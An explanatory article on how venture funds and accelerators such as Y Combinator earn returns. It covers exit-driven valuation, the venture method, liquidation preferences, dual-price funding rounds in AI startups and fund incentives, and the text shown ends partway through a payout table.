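# Investor incentives in AI startups: exit-driven valuation, the greater-fool problem and accelerator stakes

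## How venture funds and accelerators earn their money

A venture fund buys a minority stake in a young private company, often before the company makes a profit, and holds it for years. Such shares almost never pay dividends, so the fund earns its return when it sells them, which investors call an exit. Another company may buy the startup, the startup may list its shares on a stock exchange, or the fund may resell its stake privately. An accelerator earns its return in much the same way, but it invests earlier and in smaller sums. It takes startups in batches through a programme of a few months and gets a few percent of each company.

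According to PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report*, AI is a primary driver of the growing concentration of value among American unicorns (private startups valued at $1 billion or more). The ten largest accounted for 51.8% of the value of all unicorns at the end of 2025, up from 18.5% three years earlier. Investors in these companies earn mostly by selling their shares, so people disagree about how much weight their enthusiasm deserves as evidence. Critics charge that investors can profit whether or not a business lasts. Defenders answer that a sale price is a forecast of profits and that exits free money for new companies. Both arguments depend on who pays whom and when.

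### The fund and its managers

A venture fund is usually a partnership with a fixed life. Its limited partners (LPs), typically institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, supply nearly all the money but do not manage it. Its general partners (GPs) choose the companies and decide when to sell. In *Public to Private Equity in the United States*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) count venture funds as private equity and put the life of a private equity fund at about ten years, with options to extend. The fund buys stakes in companies for roughly the first five years, then sells them and returns the money over the next five.

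LPs commit a sum, and the GPs call for portions of it as they find companies to back. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* draws on some 2,000 funds that use the company's administration software. Most recent venture vintages (a vintage is the year in which a fund started) had deployed about 80% of their capital after nearly four years. The median 2022 fund had deployed 67%.

GPs earn a yearly management fee based on the size of the fund and a share of its profit, called carried interest or carry. The median venture fund at Carta charges 2% a year during the investment period and takes 20% of profits. GPs also put in a little of their own money, with a median commitment of 1.7% of the fund.

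Suppose LPs commit $100 million, of which $15 million goes to fees over the fund's life and $85 million is invested. After ten years, the fund has sold all its shares for $250 million. In the simplest arrangement, the LPs first get back their full $100 million, including the money spent on fees. The remaining $150 million is profit, and the GPs take $30 million of it as carry. The LPs end up with $220 million, or 2.2 times what they paid in, although the shares sold for 2.9 times what the fund paid for them. If the shares had sold for only $90 million, the LPs would have lost $10 million, and the GPs would have kept their fees but earned no carry. These figures ignore the GPs' own commitment and the minimum return that some funds promise LPs before any carry. Carry gives GPs a share of any profit, but they bear losses only on their own small commitment, which can affect how much risk they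 choose to take.

### Rounds, prices and classes of share

A startup raises money in rounds. The early one is usually called the seed round, and later ones are called Series A, Series B and so on. In a priced round, the company creates new shares and sells them at an agreed price. If a company with 8 million shares sells 2 million new ones at $5 each, it receives $10 million and the buyers own 20% of it. The post-money valuation is the new price multiplied by all the shares, here $5 times 10 million, or $50 million. This applies the price investors paid for 20% of the company to the 80% they did not buy.

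A founder with 4 million of those shares owned half the company before the round and owns 40% after it, a reduction called dilution. Dilution doesn't necessarily make the founder poorer. If the shares were worth $2 before the round, the founder's holding has gone from $8 million to $20 million on paper. But an owner's percentage falls with each new round unless they buy more shares, and a round that sells 20% of a company multiplies every existing owner's percentage by 0.8.

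Founders and employees usually hold common shares, while investors buy preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The most important of these is the liquidation preference, the right to get money back before the common shareholders when someone buys the company. In its usual form, investors can either take back their original investment or convert to common shares and receive a percentage of the price. If the company above sells for $30 million, a 20 percent share would be $6 million, so the investors take back their $10 million instead, and everyone else divides the remaining $20 million. If it sells for $200 million, they convert and collect $40 million. The two options are worth the same at $50 million, the post-money valuation. Some contracts promise investors more, such as twice their investment. A post-money valuation does not account for these rights, because it applies the price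 of a preferred share to common shares that lack them.

In a stock-market listing, by contrast, preferred shares normally convert into common shares, which insiders cannot sell until a lock-up period ends.

Most startups have no profits to judge, so buyers in these rounds look at revenue. For a company that sells subscriptions, the standard figure is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income scaled up to a year. A startup that collects $1 million of subscriptions in November reports ARR of $12 million, but whether it receives that much over the next twelve months depends on its customers staying. If 5% of them leave each month and no new ones arrive, it will collect about $8.7 million. Exit-driven valuation, which prices a startup by what its shares should fetch at exit, often starts from ARR.

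### Paper gains and cash

A fund has to report what its stakes are worth long before it sells any, and it most often bases the value on the share price in a startup's latest funding round. When a new investor pays more per share than the fund did, the fund raises the recorded value of its stake. This increase is called a mark-up, and it brings the fund no money. Distributions are the cash or tradable shares that a fund has returned to its LPs.

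Venture funds report their returns with two ratios. Total value to paid-in capital (TVPI) is the distributions plus the recorded value of unsold stakes, divided by what the limited partners (LPs) have paid in. Distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) counts only the distributions. A fund that has called $100 million, returned $20 million and still holds stakes it values at $130 million has a TVPI of 1.5x and a DPI of 0.2x. The two ratios are equal at the end of a fund's life, because it has no stakes left to sell.

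Venture funds' paper returns and cash returns are now far apart. Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026) covers 2,775 funds that started between 2017 and the first quarter of 2026. Median TVPI had risen for six quarters in every vintage from 2017 to 2024 because startup valuations were rising again, but cash distributions remained low. Fewer than 20% of the funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid back what their LPs put in, and fewer than half of those from 2019 and 2020 had returned anything at all. Distributions were also low at AngelList, a platform that runs many small early-stage funds. *Fund Benchmarks* (Othman, 2026) reports that the median 2017 fund there had distributed 0.34x by July 2026, nine years into a life of about ten. Small funds dominate both samples (89% of Carta's are below $100 million), so the medians are a poor guide to the few very large funds.

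The delay is partly because companies stay private longer than they used to, since private investors are willing to keep funding them. Mauboussin and Callahan note that exits, as a share of the assets private equity funds manage, have been below their historical average in recent years. However, the amount US companies raised in initial public offerings in the first half of 2026 would rank among the highest full-year totals in decades.

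Mark-ups can also reverse. Startup valuations rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then fell, and the median 2017 fund in Othman's data has lost roughly a quarter of its TVPI since the peak in early 2022. A startup that has not raised money since then has no newer price, so its recorded value can stay above what anyone would pay. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount on the secondary market, where holders of private shares resell them. At that discount, a stake still on the books at its 2021 price of $10 million would sell for about $4.1 million.

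### Why a few companies pay for the rest

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, but their possible gain has no limit. Young companies are unusually likely to produce either very large losses or very large gains. A software startup that fails has few assets to sell, so its investors may get nothing. One that succeeds can serve millions more customers with the same product at a low cost per customer, and its success makes the next funding round easier to raise.

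Levine (2019) reports in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much* that almost two thirds of venture financings failed to return the capital, and only about 4% returned more than ten times the money, according to deal records compiled by the venture firm Correlation Ventures. A hypothetical fund with roughly these proportions, and invented average returns for each group, might invest $1 million in each of 100 startups. If 65 return 30 cents on the dollar, 31 return double, and four return thirty times the money, the groups bring in $19.5 million, $62 million, and $120 million. The total is $201.5 million, but without the four it would be $81.5 million, a loss.

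The same portfolio illustrates a point from the *Enterprising Investor* blog of CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, that venture returns depend on the entry price, the avoidance of losses and the frequency of extreme winners, but not equally. If the fund had recovered twice as much from its 65 losers, it would have gained $19.5 million. Missing two of the four winners would have cost it about $60 million. Paying double for every stake would have halved its total proceeds, and the fund would have barely broken even.

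A newer dataset is similarly skewed. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) used public records of funding rounds for 26,522 startups founded between 2010 and 2022. (This figure adds the counts at three funding stages, so a company that raised several rounds seems to appear more than once.) For each startup, they divided the amount raised in the next round by the amount raised in the current one, entering zero if no new round came within three years. The average multiple was about 1.78, but most startups were close to one or below it, and a small number reached about ten. In roughly 18% of investors' portfolios, no company raised again.

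These multiples compare the sizes of funding rounds, not the proceeds of sales. The researchers had no valuations, so a multiple measures growth only if companies sell about the same fraction of themselves in each round. A zero could be a startup that has become self-supporting, though they think failure is more likely, particularly at early stages. They mainly wanted to test for investor skill, so they rebuilt every portfolio 1,000 times, replacing each company with a random one from the same year, industry and region. They found high multiples about as often in the random portfolios as in the real ones, so even a very good record may owe a lot to having held one of the few winners.

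Returns are skewed across funds as well as across companies. In Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* (2026), the median fund of the 2019 vintage had a TVPI of 1.33x, the 75th-percentile fund 1.9x and the 90th-percentile fund 3.01x.

### What an accelerator buys

Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator, began in 2005, when Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell decided to fund about ten startups at once over a summer. A 2022 profile in The Generalist, a business publication, put the number at nearly 400 startups per programme. Each programme ends with a Demo Day, where founders present their companies to venture investors. Y Combinator started by giving about $20,000 for 6% of a company, and by 2018 it was giving $150,000, according to *A New Standard Deal* (Ralston, 2020). The deal for batches from early 2021 was $125,000 for 7%.

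Y Combinator currently invests $500,000 in each startup it accepts, according to Nathoo's *The Y Combinator Deal*. It commits the money on the day of acceptance, with no milestones to meet. It signs two simple agreements for future equity, or safes, and receives no shares that day. Under a safe, as Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes, the investor pays now and the contract automatically turns into shares when the startup next holds a priced round.

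The $125,000 safe converts into a fixed 7% of the company. Most safes carry a valuation cap, a ceiling on the valuation at which the money converts, and a lower cap gives the investor more shares. Instead of a cap, the $375,000 safe has a "most favoured nation" clause, which gives Y Combinator the best terms that the startup grants to any other safe investor before the priced round. If the lowest cap among those investors' safes is $15 million, the $375,000 buys $375,000 / $15,000,000, or 2.5%. Together with the 7%, Y Combinator would then hold 9.5%.

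The calculation at a priced round follows a set order. First, all the safes convert into preferred shares, and Y Combinator gets 7% of all the company's equity at that point. The company then creates or enlarges its employee option pool, and the new investors' money comes in last. Both the pool and the new money dilute Y Combinator and the other existing shareholders.

Y Combinator also has the right to buy shares in later rounds, which lets it slow its dilution. To keep a 7% stake through a $4 million round, an owner would have to buy 7% of the new shares for $280,000. Y Combinator charges startups no fee, though some accelerators do.

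Y Combinator's $125,000 for 7% implies a valuation of about $1.8 million. The whole $500,000 deal implies about $5.3 million if the $375,000 safe converts at its $15 million cap. Walker (2025), in *The YC Deal Is Right in Line With Market SAFE Terms*, compared the deal with Carta's data and found that startups raising $500,000 in 2025 sold a median of 7%. That comparison counts Y Combinator's stake as 7% and leaves out whatever the safe adds.

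Entrepreneur First, a rival that also helps people find co-founders, asked for a larger share. In 2022, according to The Generalist, it paid between $54,000 and $98,500 for 10% of a startup, depending on location, plus a stipend for the founders.

Like a fund, an accelerator waits for exits, and most of its companies never produce a large one. Of the startups that went through Y Combinator before 2015, The Generalist found that 40% had closed, 29% had been acquired, 30% were still running and 1.4% had gone public. Y Combinator itself ran at a loss for about six years, until Salesforce agreed in late 2010 to buy one of its startups, Heroku, for $212 million in cash. Before dilution, a 6% stake would have been worth $12.7 million.

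### A 7% stake from cheque to sale

Suppose an accelerator pays $125,000 for 7% of a startup, and the startup then raises three rounds, each of which gives 20% of the company to new investors and new employee options. The accelerator's stake shrinks to 7% × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.584%. The valuations given below for these rounds are invented. The example leaves out the $375,000 part of Y Combinator's deal, all liquidation preferences and any shares the accelerator buys later.

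| Event | Company's price | Accelerator's stake | Recorded value | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe converts | – | 7% | $125,000 (cost) | 0 |
| After round one | $20 million | 5.6% | $1.12 million | 0 |
| After round two | $45 million | 4.48% | $2.02 million | 0 |
| After round three | $80 million | 3.584% | $2.87 million | 0 |
| Sale, modest case | $100 million | 3.584% | – | $3.58 million |
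| Sale, large case | $1 billion | 3.584% | – | $35.84 million |

After the third round, the accelerator can report a stake worth about 23 times its cost, but it has received no cash. If the startup shuts down the next year, the accelerator gets nothing. If the startup sells for $100 million, the accelerator collects about $3.6 million, enough to cover 28 investments of $125,000, including this one. A $1 billion sale brings in about $36 million, enough to cover 286.

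## Exit-driven valuation: pricing a startup by its expected sale

The accelerator example took the startup's price at each round as given. Investors often reach that price by working backwards from a sale. They guess what the company might sell for in several years, allow for the dilution of their stake before then, and work out the most they can pay today and still earn the return they want. This approach, called exit-driven valuation, needs no direct forecast of the startup's profits. The standard way to do it is the venture capital method, or venture method for short.

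### The venture method

Suppose an investor puts in I dollars at a post-money valuation of P, and so gets a fraction I/P of the company. Later rounds shrink that stake to a fraction r of its original size. If the company then sells for E, the investor collects (I/P) × r × E. An investor who wants at least M times the money back needs

(I / P) × r × E ≥ M × I

The size of the cheque cancels out, which leaves a ceiling on the price:

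P ≤ E × r ÷ M

In words, the acceptable post-money valuation is the expected exit value, times the share kept after dilution, divided by the required multiple.

Suppose a startup might sell for $1 billion in seven years, and an investor expects to keep 60% of the original stake and wants 20 times the money invested. The highest valuation that meets that target is $1 billion × 0.6 ÷ 20, or $30 million. At that valuation, $6 million buys 20% of the company. Dilution reduces the stake to 12%, which is worth $120 million at the sale, or 20 times the investment.

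The multiple is as high as twenty because the "expected exit" in this formula is the price if things go well, so the multiple has to cover the cases where they don't. If the startup has a 15% chance of reaching the $1 billion sale and otherwise returns nothing, the investor makes three times the money on average, or about 17% a year over seven years. Even 15% may be too high. In the deal records that Levine reported, only about 4% of financings returned more than ten times the money, and at a 4% chance of success the same deal would return 80 cents on the dollar on average. An investor could instead put the probability into the exit value, using $150 million in place of $1 billion, and ask for a multiple of three, which gives the same $30 million ceiling. Using $150 million with a multiple of twenty would count the risk of failure twice.

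Now suppose the startup's founders, product and customers stay the same, but similar companies begin to sell for more. The $1 billion expected exit came from a guess that the startup would have annual revenue of $250 million when it sold, and that buyers would pay four times revenue. If buyers are now paying 12 times revenue, the expected exit is $3 billion and the ceiling rises from $30 million to $90 million.

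On paper the investor is no worse off. At $90 million, $6 million buys 6.7% of the company, which dilution cuts to 4%, and 4% of $3 billion is again $120 million. The founders gain because they give up a third as much of the company for the same cheque. But the investor now depends on buyers still paying 12 times revenue in seven years. If the multiple has fallen back to four by then, the 4% stake is worth $40 million in the good case. With a 15% chance of the good case, the investor gets back $6 million on average, which only recovers the original investment.

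Competition between funds also raises valuations. A fund that will settle for ten times its money can pay twice as much for the same startup as one that wants twenty times. The formula assumes the startup will be sold, but *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports from PitchBook data that unicorns are getting older while exits remain rare.

### Pricing and valuing

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor who has written on valuation, distinguishes between valuing a company from its cash flows, growth and risk and pricing it by what others are paying for similar companies. In a blog post, he argues that venture capitalists almost always price companies rather than value them.

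He describes several ways investors set a price. They may start from what investors paid in the company's last round. They may take the price of a similar private company and scale it by revenue or another measure, such as the number of users. If similar companies are publicly traded, they may use those prices and subtract perhaps 20% or 30%, because private shares are harder to sell. His "forward pricing" is another name for the venture method, in which investors forecast revenue or earnings a few years ahead, apply a multiple, and discount the result to today at a target rate of return. The target rate has to cover the risk that the company fails and the fear of dilution, and investors also use it to negotiate. An investor who has already raised the rate to allow for dilution should not also multiply by 0.6, because that would count dilution twice.

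Prices can move very fast when investors start from the last round's valuation. Cognition, which makes the AI coding tool Devin, was valued at $48 billion in September 2026. By late October it was considering a round at $70 billion to $80 billion, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). The September price may be a sensible starting point for the next investor, but another investor arrived at it in much the same way, by starting from the round before.

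Another way to value the startup in the earlier example is to discount its future profits. Suppose that in the year after the sale it takes in $250 million and turns 20% of that, or $50 million, into cash for its owners. Suppose also that this cash grows by 5% a year forever, and that owners want a return of 10% a year for bearing the risk. The present value of this cash is $50 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $1 billion. That is four times revenue, so a buyer who pays four times revenue pays exactly what the profits are worth.

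By the same arithmetic, a buyer who pays 12 times revenue has to believe either that the company's cash will grow by about 8.3% a year forever, which would eventually make the company larger than the economy it sells to, or that the company will keep 60 cents of every dollar of revenue. A buyer could reach $3 billion with less extreme assumptions, such as several years of very fast growth before growth settles down. But the buyer would have to state those assumptions, and using a multiple copied from other deals lets everyone leave them unstated.

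Pricing a startup by its expected sale gives the same result as pricing it by its future profits when the final buyer values those profits correctly. The sale price is then the present value of the profits, so every earlier price that investors derive from it also depends on them. Early investors don't have to forecast the profits themselves, because the final buyer will. The two methods give different results when the final buyer misjudges the profits or knowingly overpays in the hope of reselling, or when the investor misjudges what buyers will pay in seven years. The sale price can also be too low, because a sound company that comes up for sale when few buyers are looking will sell for less than its profits are worth.

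An investor who sells before the mistake comes to light has no reason to care which of these has happened. Damodaran makes the same point when he says that success in venture capital depends less on the profits of the companies you build than on the prices at which you get in and out, though he insists he doesn't mean it as a criticism. He also points out that the investor's interest in the price reverses once the deal is done. Before the deal, a low price buys a larger stake for the same money. Afterwards, a high price makes the portfolio look better and means that the next round dilutes the investor less.

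### A drug, a subscription business and a lab with no product

Some startups are built to be sold, and this is considered normal. A small drug company may take one compound through early trials, then sell itself to a large pharmaceutical firm that already has factories and a sales force, without ever earning a profit. Suppose, hypothetically, that the drug needs another $150 million of trials, has a one in four chance of approval, and would bring the large firm profits with a present value of $2 billion if approved. A quarter of $2 billion is $500 million, and subtracting the $150 million for trials makes the startup worth $350 million to that firm. If the startup had to build its own sales force, the approved drug might be worth only $1.4 billion, and the company $200 million.

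Investors who price the startup by what the large firm will pay are using exit-driven valuation. They also come close to valuing the startup, because they can forecast the buyer's profits about as well as the buyer can by estimating the number of patients, the likely price and the usual rate of approval. The $150 million gap between the two figures is real value that comes from moving the drug to a firm better able to profit from it. A startup's sale price can therefore depend entirely on the buyer's expected profits, even if the startup never intends to make a profit alone.

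The valuation of an AI company that sells subscriptions is less closely tied to its expected sale. Investors usually multiply the company's annual recurring revenue (ARR) by the multiple that similar companies have fetched. Serval, whose AI software handles requests to company IT helpdesks, was valued at $220 million in an early round on ARR of $1 million, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *This Controversial Fundraising Hack Is Booming* (Sherry, 2026).

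A multiple of 220 isn't absurd in itself, since a company can outgrow a very small ARR in a few months. Running the venture method backwards shows roughly how much Serval has to grow. An investor who wants ten times the money and expects to keep 60% of the stake needs an exit of about $3.7 billion. If buyers at that point pay ten times ARR, Serval's ARR must reach about $367 million. Small changes in revenue also change the price a lot. One new customer paying $10,000 a month adds $120,000 to ARR, which at a multiple of 220 raises the valuation by about $26 million.

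ARR also doesn't account for costs. Suppose two startups each have ARR of $10 million. One keeps 80 cents of each dollar after paying to serve its customers, while the other pays 60 cents of each dollar to the company whose AI model it runs on. Valued at the same multiple of ARR, they get the same price, even though the first can pay its owners a good deal more over time.

A research lab without a product has no ARR to multiply. Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by David Silver, raised a $1.1 billion seed round at a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the law firm that advised the lab. Silver is known for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* places the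 lab among Europe's most valuable AI startups without a product. Excluding the $1.1 billion of new cash, investors valued the founder, his colleagues and an idea at $4 billion.

Sequoia, which led the round with Lightspeed Venture Partners, published its reasons in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, where Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover knowledge through its own experience, without first being trained on existing data. This is a bet on a research programme, and a discounted-profit calculation would be of little use because every line would be a guess. Under the formula, an investor who wants ten times the money and expects to keep 60% of the stake needs the lab to be worth $85 billion at exit, and one who would settle for five times needs $42.5 billion. The definition of exit-driven valuation fits this case better than the other two, because investors have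 almost nothing except the expected exit on which to base a price.

### What a headline valuation measures

Like any post-money valuation, Ineffable's $5.1 billion leaves out the newest investors' liquidation preference, which can make a large difference, so it isn't what anyone would pay for the whole company. The startup in the earlier example that sold 20% of itself for $10 million has a post-money valuation of $50 million. Suppose it has a one in four chance of selling for $125 million and a three in four chance of selling for $5 million. If it sells for $125 million, the new investors convert to common shares and take $25 million. If it sells for $5 million, their liquidation preference gives them all of it. On average they get $10 million, so they paid a fair price, ignoring the wait for the sale.

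On average the whole company will fetch only $35 million, though, so the post-money valuation is 43% too high. Everyone else's 80% is worth $25 million on average, not the $40 million that the headline valuation implies. Nobody made a mistake in the deal, but the post-money valuation treats two different kinds of share as if they were the same.

Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured this error for 135 US unicorns. They used the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out what each class of share gets and when, to work out who would be paid what at every possible exit price. The average company in the sample had eight classes of share. Gornall and Strebulaev then replaced the two outcomes in the example above with a range of outcomes, using option-pricing mathematics, and solved for the company value at which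 the newest shares would be worth exactly what their buyers had paid, which they call fair value.

In the final version of the paper, from December 2019, the post-money valuations of the 135 companies averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double fair value. The headline valuations overstated the value of common shares by an average of 56%. At fair value, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion and so were not unicorns.

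Much of the gap came from special promises to recent investors. About 30% of the companies had put their newest investors ahead of all others in the queue for repayment, 24% had let them block a stock-market listing at a low price, and 15% had guaranteed them a return in a listing. The payments company Square made several of these promises in October 2014, when it sold shares at $15.46 each. That price multiplied by 388 million shares gave the $6 billion valuation reported in the financial press. But Square had promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share in a sale and $18.56 in a listing, ahead of everybody else. Gornall and Strebulaev put the company's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square listed in November 2015 at $9 a share, the 2014 investors received enough extra shares to have $18.56 worth for each one they had bought, while ordinary shareholders had $9 for each of theirs.

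A company's headline valuation can rise while its fair value falls. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at a valuation 36% above that of its previous round and promised the buyers twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's fair value had fallen by 67% between the two rounds.

Outsiders often miss the difference between common and preferred shares. EquityZen, a site that sells stakes in private companies, offered common shares in the shopping app Wish at a 20.6% discount to the price recent investors had paid for preferred shares, when Wish's post-money valuation was $3.7 billion. If another company had bought Wish for $750 million, those investors would have got their money back and the common shareholders would have got nothing.

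The 48% figure compares the headline valuation with a "fair value" based on the price the newest investors paid for their own, better shares. It assumes that those investors judged the company well. If they paid far too much because every other investor was doing the same, the "fair value" is too high as well. The study doesn't measure whether unicorns will earn enough to justify either valuation. The figure also shouldn't carry over unchanged to the AI rounds of 2026, because a startup with many eager investors has little need to offer them special protections, and without those the gap would be smaller.

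### One round, two prices

In the past year investors have found another way to buy shares below the headline valuation. A startup sells some shares to a favoured lead investor at one valuation, then sells more at a much higher valuation days or weeks later, and announces only the higher number. These are known as two-step, tranched or dual-price rounds.

The Wall Street Journal brought the practice to wide notice with the example of Serval, in a story The Currency republished as *The fundraising tactic AI startups are using to juice valuations*. According to the story, Serval closed a deal with Sequoia in December 2025 at a valuation of less than $400 million, then days later announced a new round at more than $1 billion. Aaru, which simulates customers for market research, did something similar. Temkin reports in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices* that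 Redpoint put most of its money into Aaru at a $450 million valuation and a smaller part at $1 billion, the price the other investors paid.

When a lead investor buys at two valuations in the same round, its real price lies between them. Suppose, with an invented split, that a fund puts $30 million into a company like Aaru at a $450 million valuation and $10 million at $1 billion. The first investment buys 6.7% and the second 1%, so the fund has paid $40 million for about 7.7% of the company. That is a valuation of roughly $520 million, while the press release would give it as $1 billion.

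The gap can be larger. Starcloud, which plans data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. According to two sources cited in Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*, the venture firm Benchmark alone had bought the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation, and the rest closed days later. Benchmark could value its holding at about four times its cost within a week.

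It is hard to say how common two-price rounds are. In Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, Louis Lehot, a lawyer who works on such deals, cites a Carta count of 20 over six to twelve months, with the pace picking up at the end of 2025. That is a tiny share of all venture rounds. But Weston Moyer, an early-stage investor, told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six other investors gave similar estimates. Both may be right, since Carta's count stops earlier and Moyer mostly sees the startups most in demand among investors. By the autumn, two-price rounds had spread to much larger companies. Baseten, which runs other companies' AI models for them, was set to raise about $2 billion, part of it at a $26 billion valuation and part at $30 billion, up from $13 billion in June, according to a Bloomberg report covered by Dina (2026) in *Baseten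 valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*. Gimlet Labs used three tranches. It announced $300 million at about $3 billion, 16 times its last valuation in PitchBook's records, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*.

Founders like dual pricing because a high headline valuation helps them recruit staff and win customers. Jason Shuman of Primary Ventures told Temkin that a huge valuation also deters other funds from backing the second and third companies in the same market. Brendan Foody, who runs the AI-training company Mercor, has been the loudest critic. *Mercor’s Brendan Foody Calls Out Sequoia, Accusing It of ‘Dual-Pricing’ Valuation Tricks* (Temkin, 2026) quotes posts on X in which he accused founders of misleading their own employees, who often hold options on common shares, and then selling shares to individual investors at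 the same inflated price.

Sequoia's Shaun Maguire replied that this had happened about five times in his seven years at the firm. He said other investors will pay several times what Sequoia will for a fashionable company, usually an AI one, so the startup sells Sequoia a stake at the lower price to get its help and sells to the others at the higher one. That is a fair description of a market in which one buyer offers more than cash, but it also implies that the lead investor didn't think the company was worth the headline valuation. Lehot defends the practice more narrowly. He thinks a higher second price is justified if something important happened between the two closings, such as a new contract or a successful product release. He warns that investors in the next round will find the first price and ask what changed.

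In Serval's case, the next round came at a higher price. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, records that Serval raised $150 million in October 2026 at a $3 billion valuation, in a round again led by Sequoia. Those who had invested at the $1 billion valuation could mark up their shares to nearly three times what they cost. The price they paid no longer looks foolish, but the new valuation comes from another funding round, and no one has yet bought the company.

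These deals also distort the data that other investors use to price startups. Someone who prices a rival startup by dividing Serval's $1 billion valuation by Serval's ARR will get a multiple at least two and a half times the one Sequoia had accepted days earlier. Before two-price rounds became popular, Damodaran warned that when investors have only a few deals to compare, one badly priced transaction can lead to many more.

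### The defence of pricing

Investors can reasonably reply that nobody can forecast the profits of a two-year-old startup. The discounted-profit calculation above put the company at $1 billion by assuming that its cash would grow at 5% a year. At 3% it would be worth about $710 million, and at 7% about $1.7 billion. That was for a mature business with known revenue. A startup's revenue forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the startup will most likely make no profit. An investor can get almost any answer from such a calculation, even though it may look more rigorous than a multiple. Damodaran notes that when venture capitalists do produce one, they usually get most of the value from a multiple applied to the final year, so it is effectively forward pricing.

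A comparable sale shows what a buyer actually paid for a similar company, often with access to its accounts. If many buyers set prices independently, their errors should partly cancel out, and the typical multiple will reflect what they have learned about how such businesses turn out. Damodaran points out that to make money, an investor only needs to be less wrong than everyone else. In a survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91% of venture capitalists thought unicorns were overvalued, which suggests that they don't take headline prices at face value.

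The strength of the defence depends on how many comparables there are and where they come from. Damodaran notes that an investor in oil companies can compare 351 listed firms in the United States or 1,029 worldwide, while someone pricing a ride-hailing startup had fewer than ten comparables. Deals in startups are also infrequent and can stop altogether after a crash, so private prices tend to fall late.

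The best comparables are purchases of whole companies by buyers who intend to keep them and earn their return from profits, because those buyers bear the loss if they overpay. Funding rounds are weaker evidence because their investors also plan to sell, and many will have used the venture method themselves. If an investor expects a $3 billion exit mainly because other startups have raised money at high multiples, and the investors in those startups reasoned the same way, then none of them has looked at the profits.

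## Why investors may be paid for a sale before profits appear

When every investor in a startup plans to sell, the company's eventual profits can look like somebody else's concern. Critics of venture capital make this into a general argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. A fund or accelerator owns a small share of each startup and makes its money by selling that share.
2. It has to sell within a few years, often before the startup earns a profit.
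3. Its managers gain more from a high price than they lose from a low one.
4. Buyers pay for the profits they expect, and they sometimes expect too much.
5. So the managers can do well by backing companies that look as if they will be profitable, whether or not they ever are.

This is a better argument than its usual short version, which blames everything on the size of the stake.

### The size of the stake

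An accelerator with 7% of a company gets 7% of the proceeds from a sale and 7% of any future profits, so the small size of its stake is not in itself a reason to prefer a sale. Suppose a startup's lifetime profits have a present value of $1 billion, and a buyer offers exactly that. The accelerator's share is worth $70 million whether it sells or holds, and a founder's half is worth $500 million either way. If the offer is $1.5 billion, both do better by selling, and if it is $600 million, both do better by waiting.

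A smaller stake weakens the incentive to help. Suppose advice would cost an investor $1 million to give and add $10 million to the company's value. An owner of half the company would give it, but an owner of 7% would gain only $700,000 and would not. This is true whether the advice would raise profits in twenty years or next year's sale price, so a small stake doesn't favour one over the other.

A minority owner also can't make the company pay out its profits. A founder in control can declare a dividend or take a bigger salary, while an owner of 7% has to wait for the majority to decide. This gives minority owners a reason to prefer a sale, but the cause is their lack of control, so an owner of 40% may have the same problem.

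Investors prefer a sale to profits of the same value only when another factor is present, such as a fund that must end, pay that rises more with gains than it falls with losses, or a buyer who overpays.

### Funds that have to end

A venture fund's ten-year life leaves its managers only five or six years between buying a stake and selling it, according to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023). Many startups take longer than that to earn a profit. The venture firm Benchmark invested in Uber in 2011, and Uber reported its first operating profit in 2023. A ten-year fund started in 2011 would have closed two years before that.

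A deadline for selling does little harm if buyers judge future profits well, but it matters when a company's value takes longer to show. Suppose a fund must sell in year eight and can back either an app company or a battery company for the same money. By year eight the app company will have millions of users, and buyers will pay $500 million for it, although its future profits are worth only $400 million. The battery company will still be testing its product, and buyers will pay $350 million, although its future profits are worth $600 million. The fund backs the app company because it will sell for more, whereas an owner with no deadline would back the battery company and keep it.

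The fund has chosen the less valuable company without deceiving anyone. The deadline would also have hurt the fund if it had backed the battery company, because it would have had to sell for $250 million less than the company was worth. Utset's *High-Powered (Mis)Incentives and Venture-Capital Contracts* describes a similar conflict inside startups. Investors want to cash out of a success or liquidate a failure early, while founders often prefer a slower pace, sometimes because it would earn more in the long run.

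Venture funds don't always have to sell their shares before the fund's term ends. Wansley and Weinstein note that venture firms are increasingly able to extend the lives of their funds, and a fund can also give listed shares to its limited partners, who may keep them for as long as they like. But the general partners choose companies years before they know whether they will get an extension.

### Pay that rewards gains more than it punishes losses

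GPs take about 20% of a fund's profit as carry, and they don't have to make good 20% of its losses. Suppose a fund has invested $100 million and its GPs can choose between two plans. The safe plan returns $100 million for certain. The gamble has a 25% chance of returning $300 million and a 75% chance of returning $20 million. Leaving aside fees, which are the same under both plans, the money divides like this:

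| Plan | Fund returns | LPs receive | GPs' carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $100 million | $100 million | 0 |
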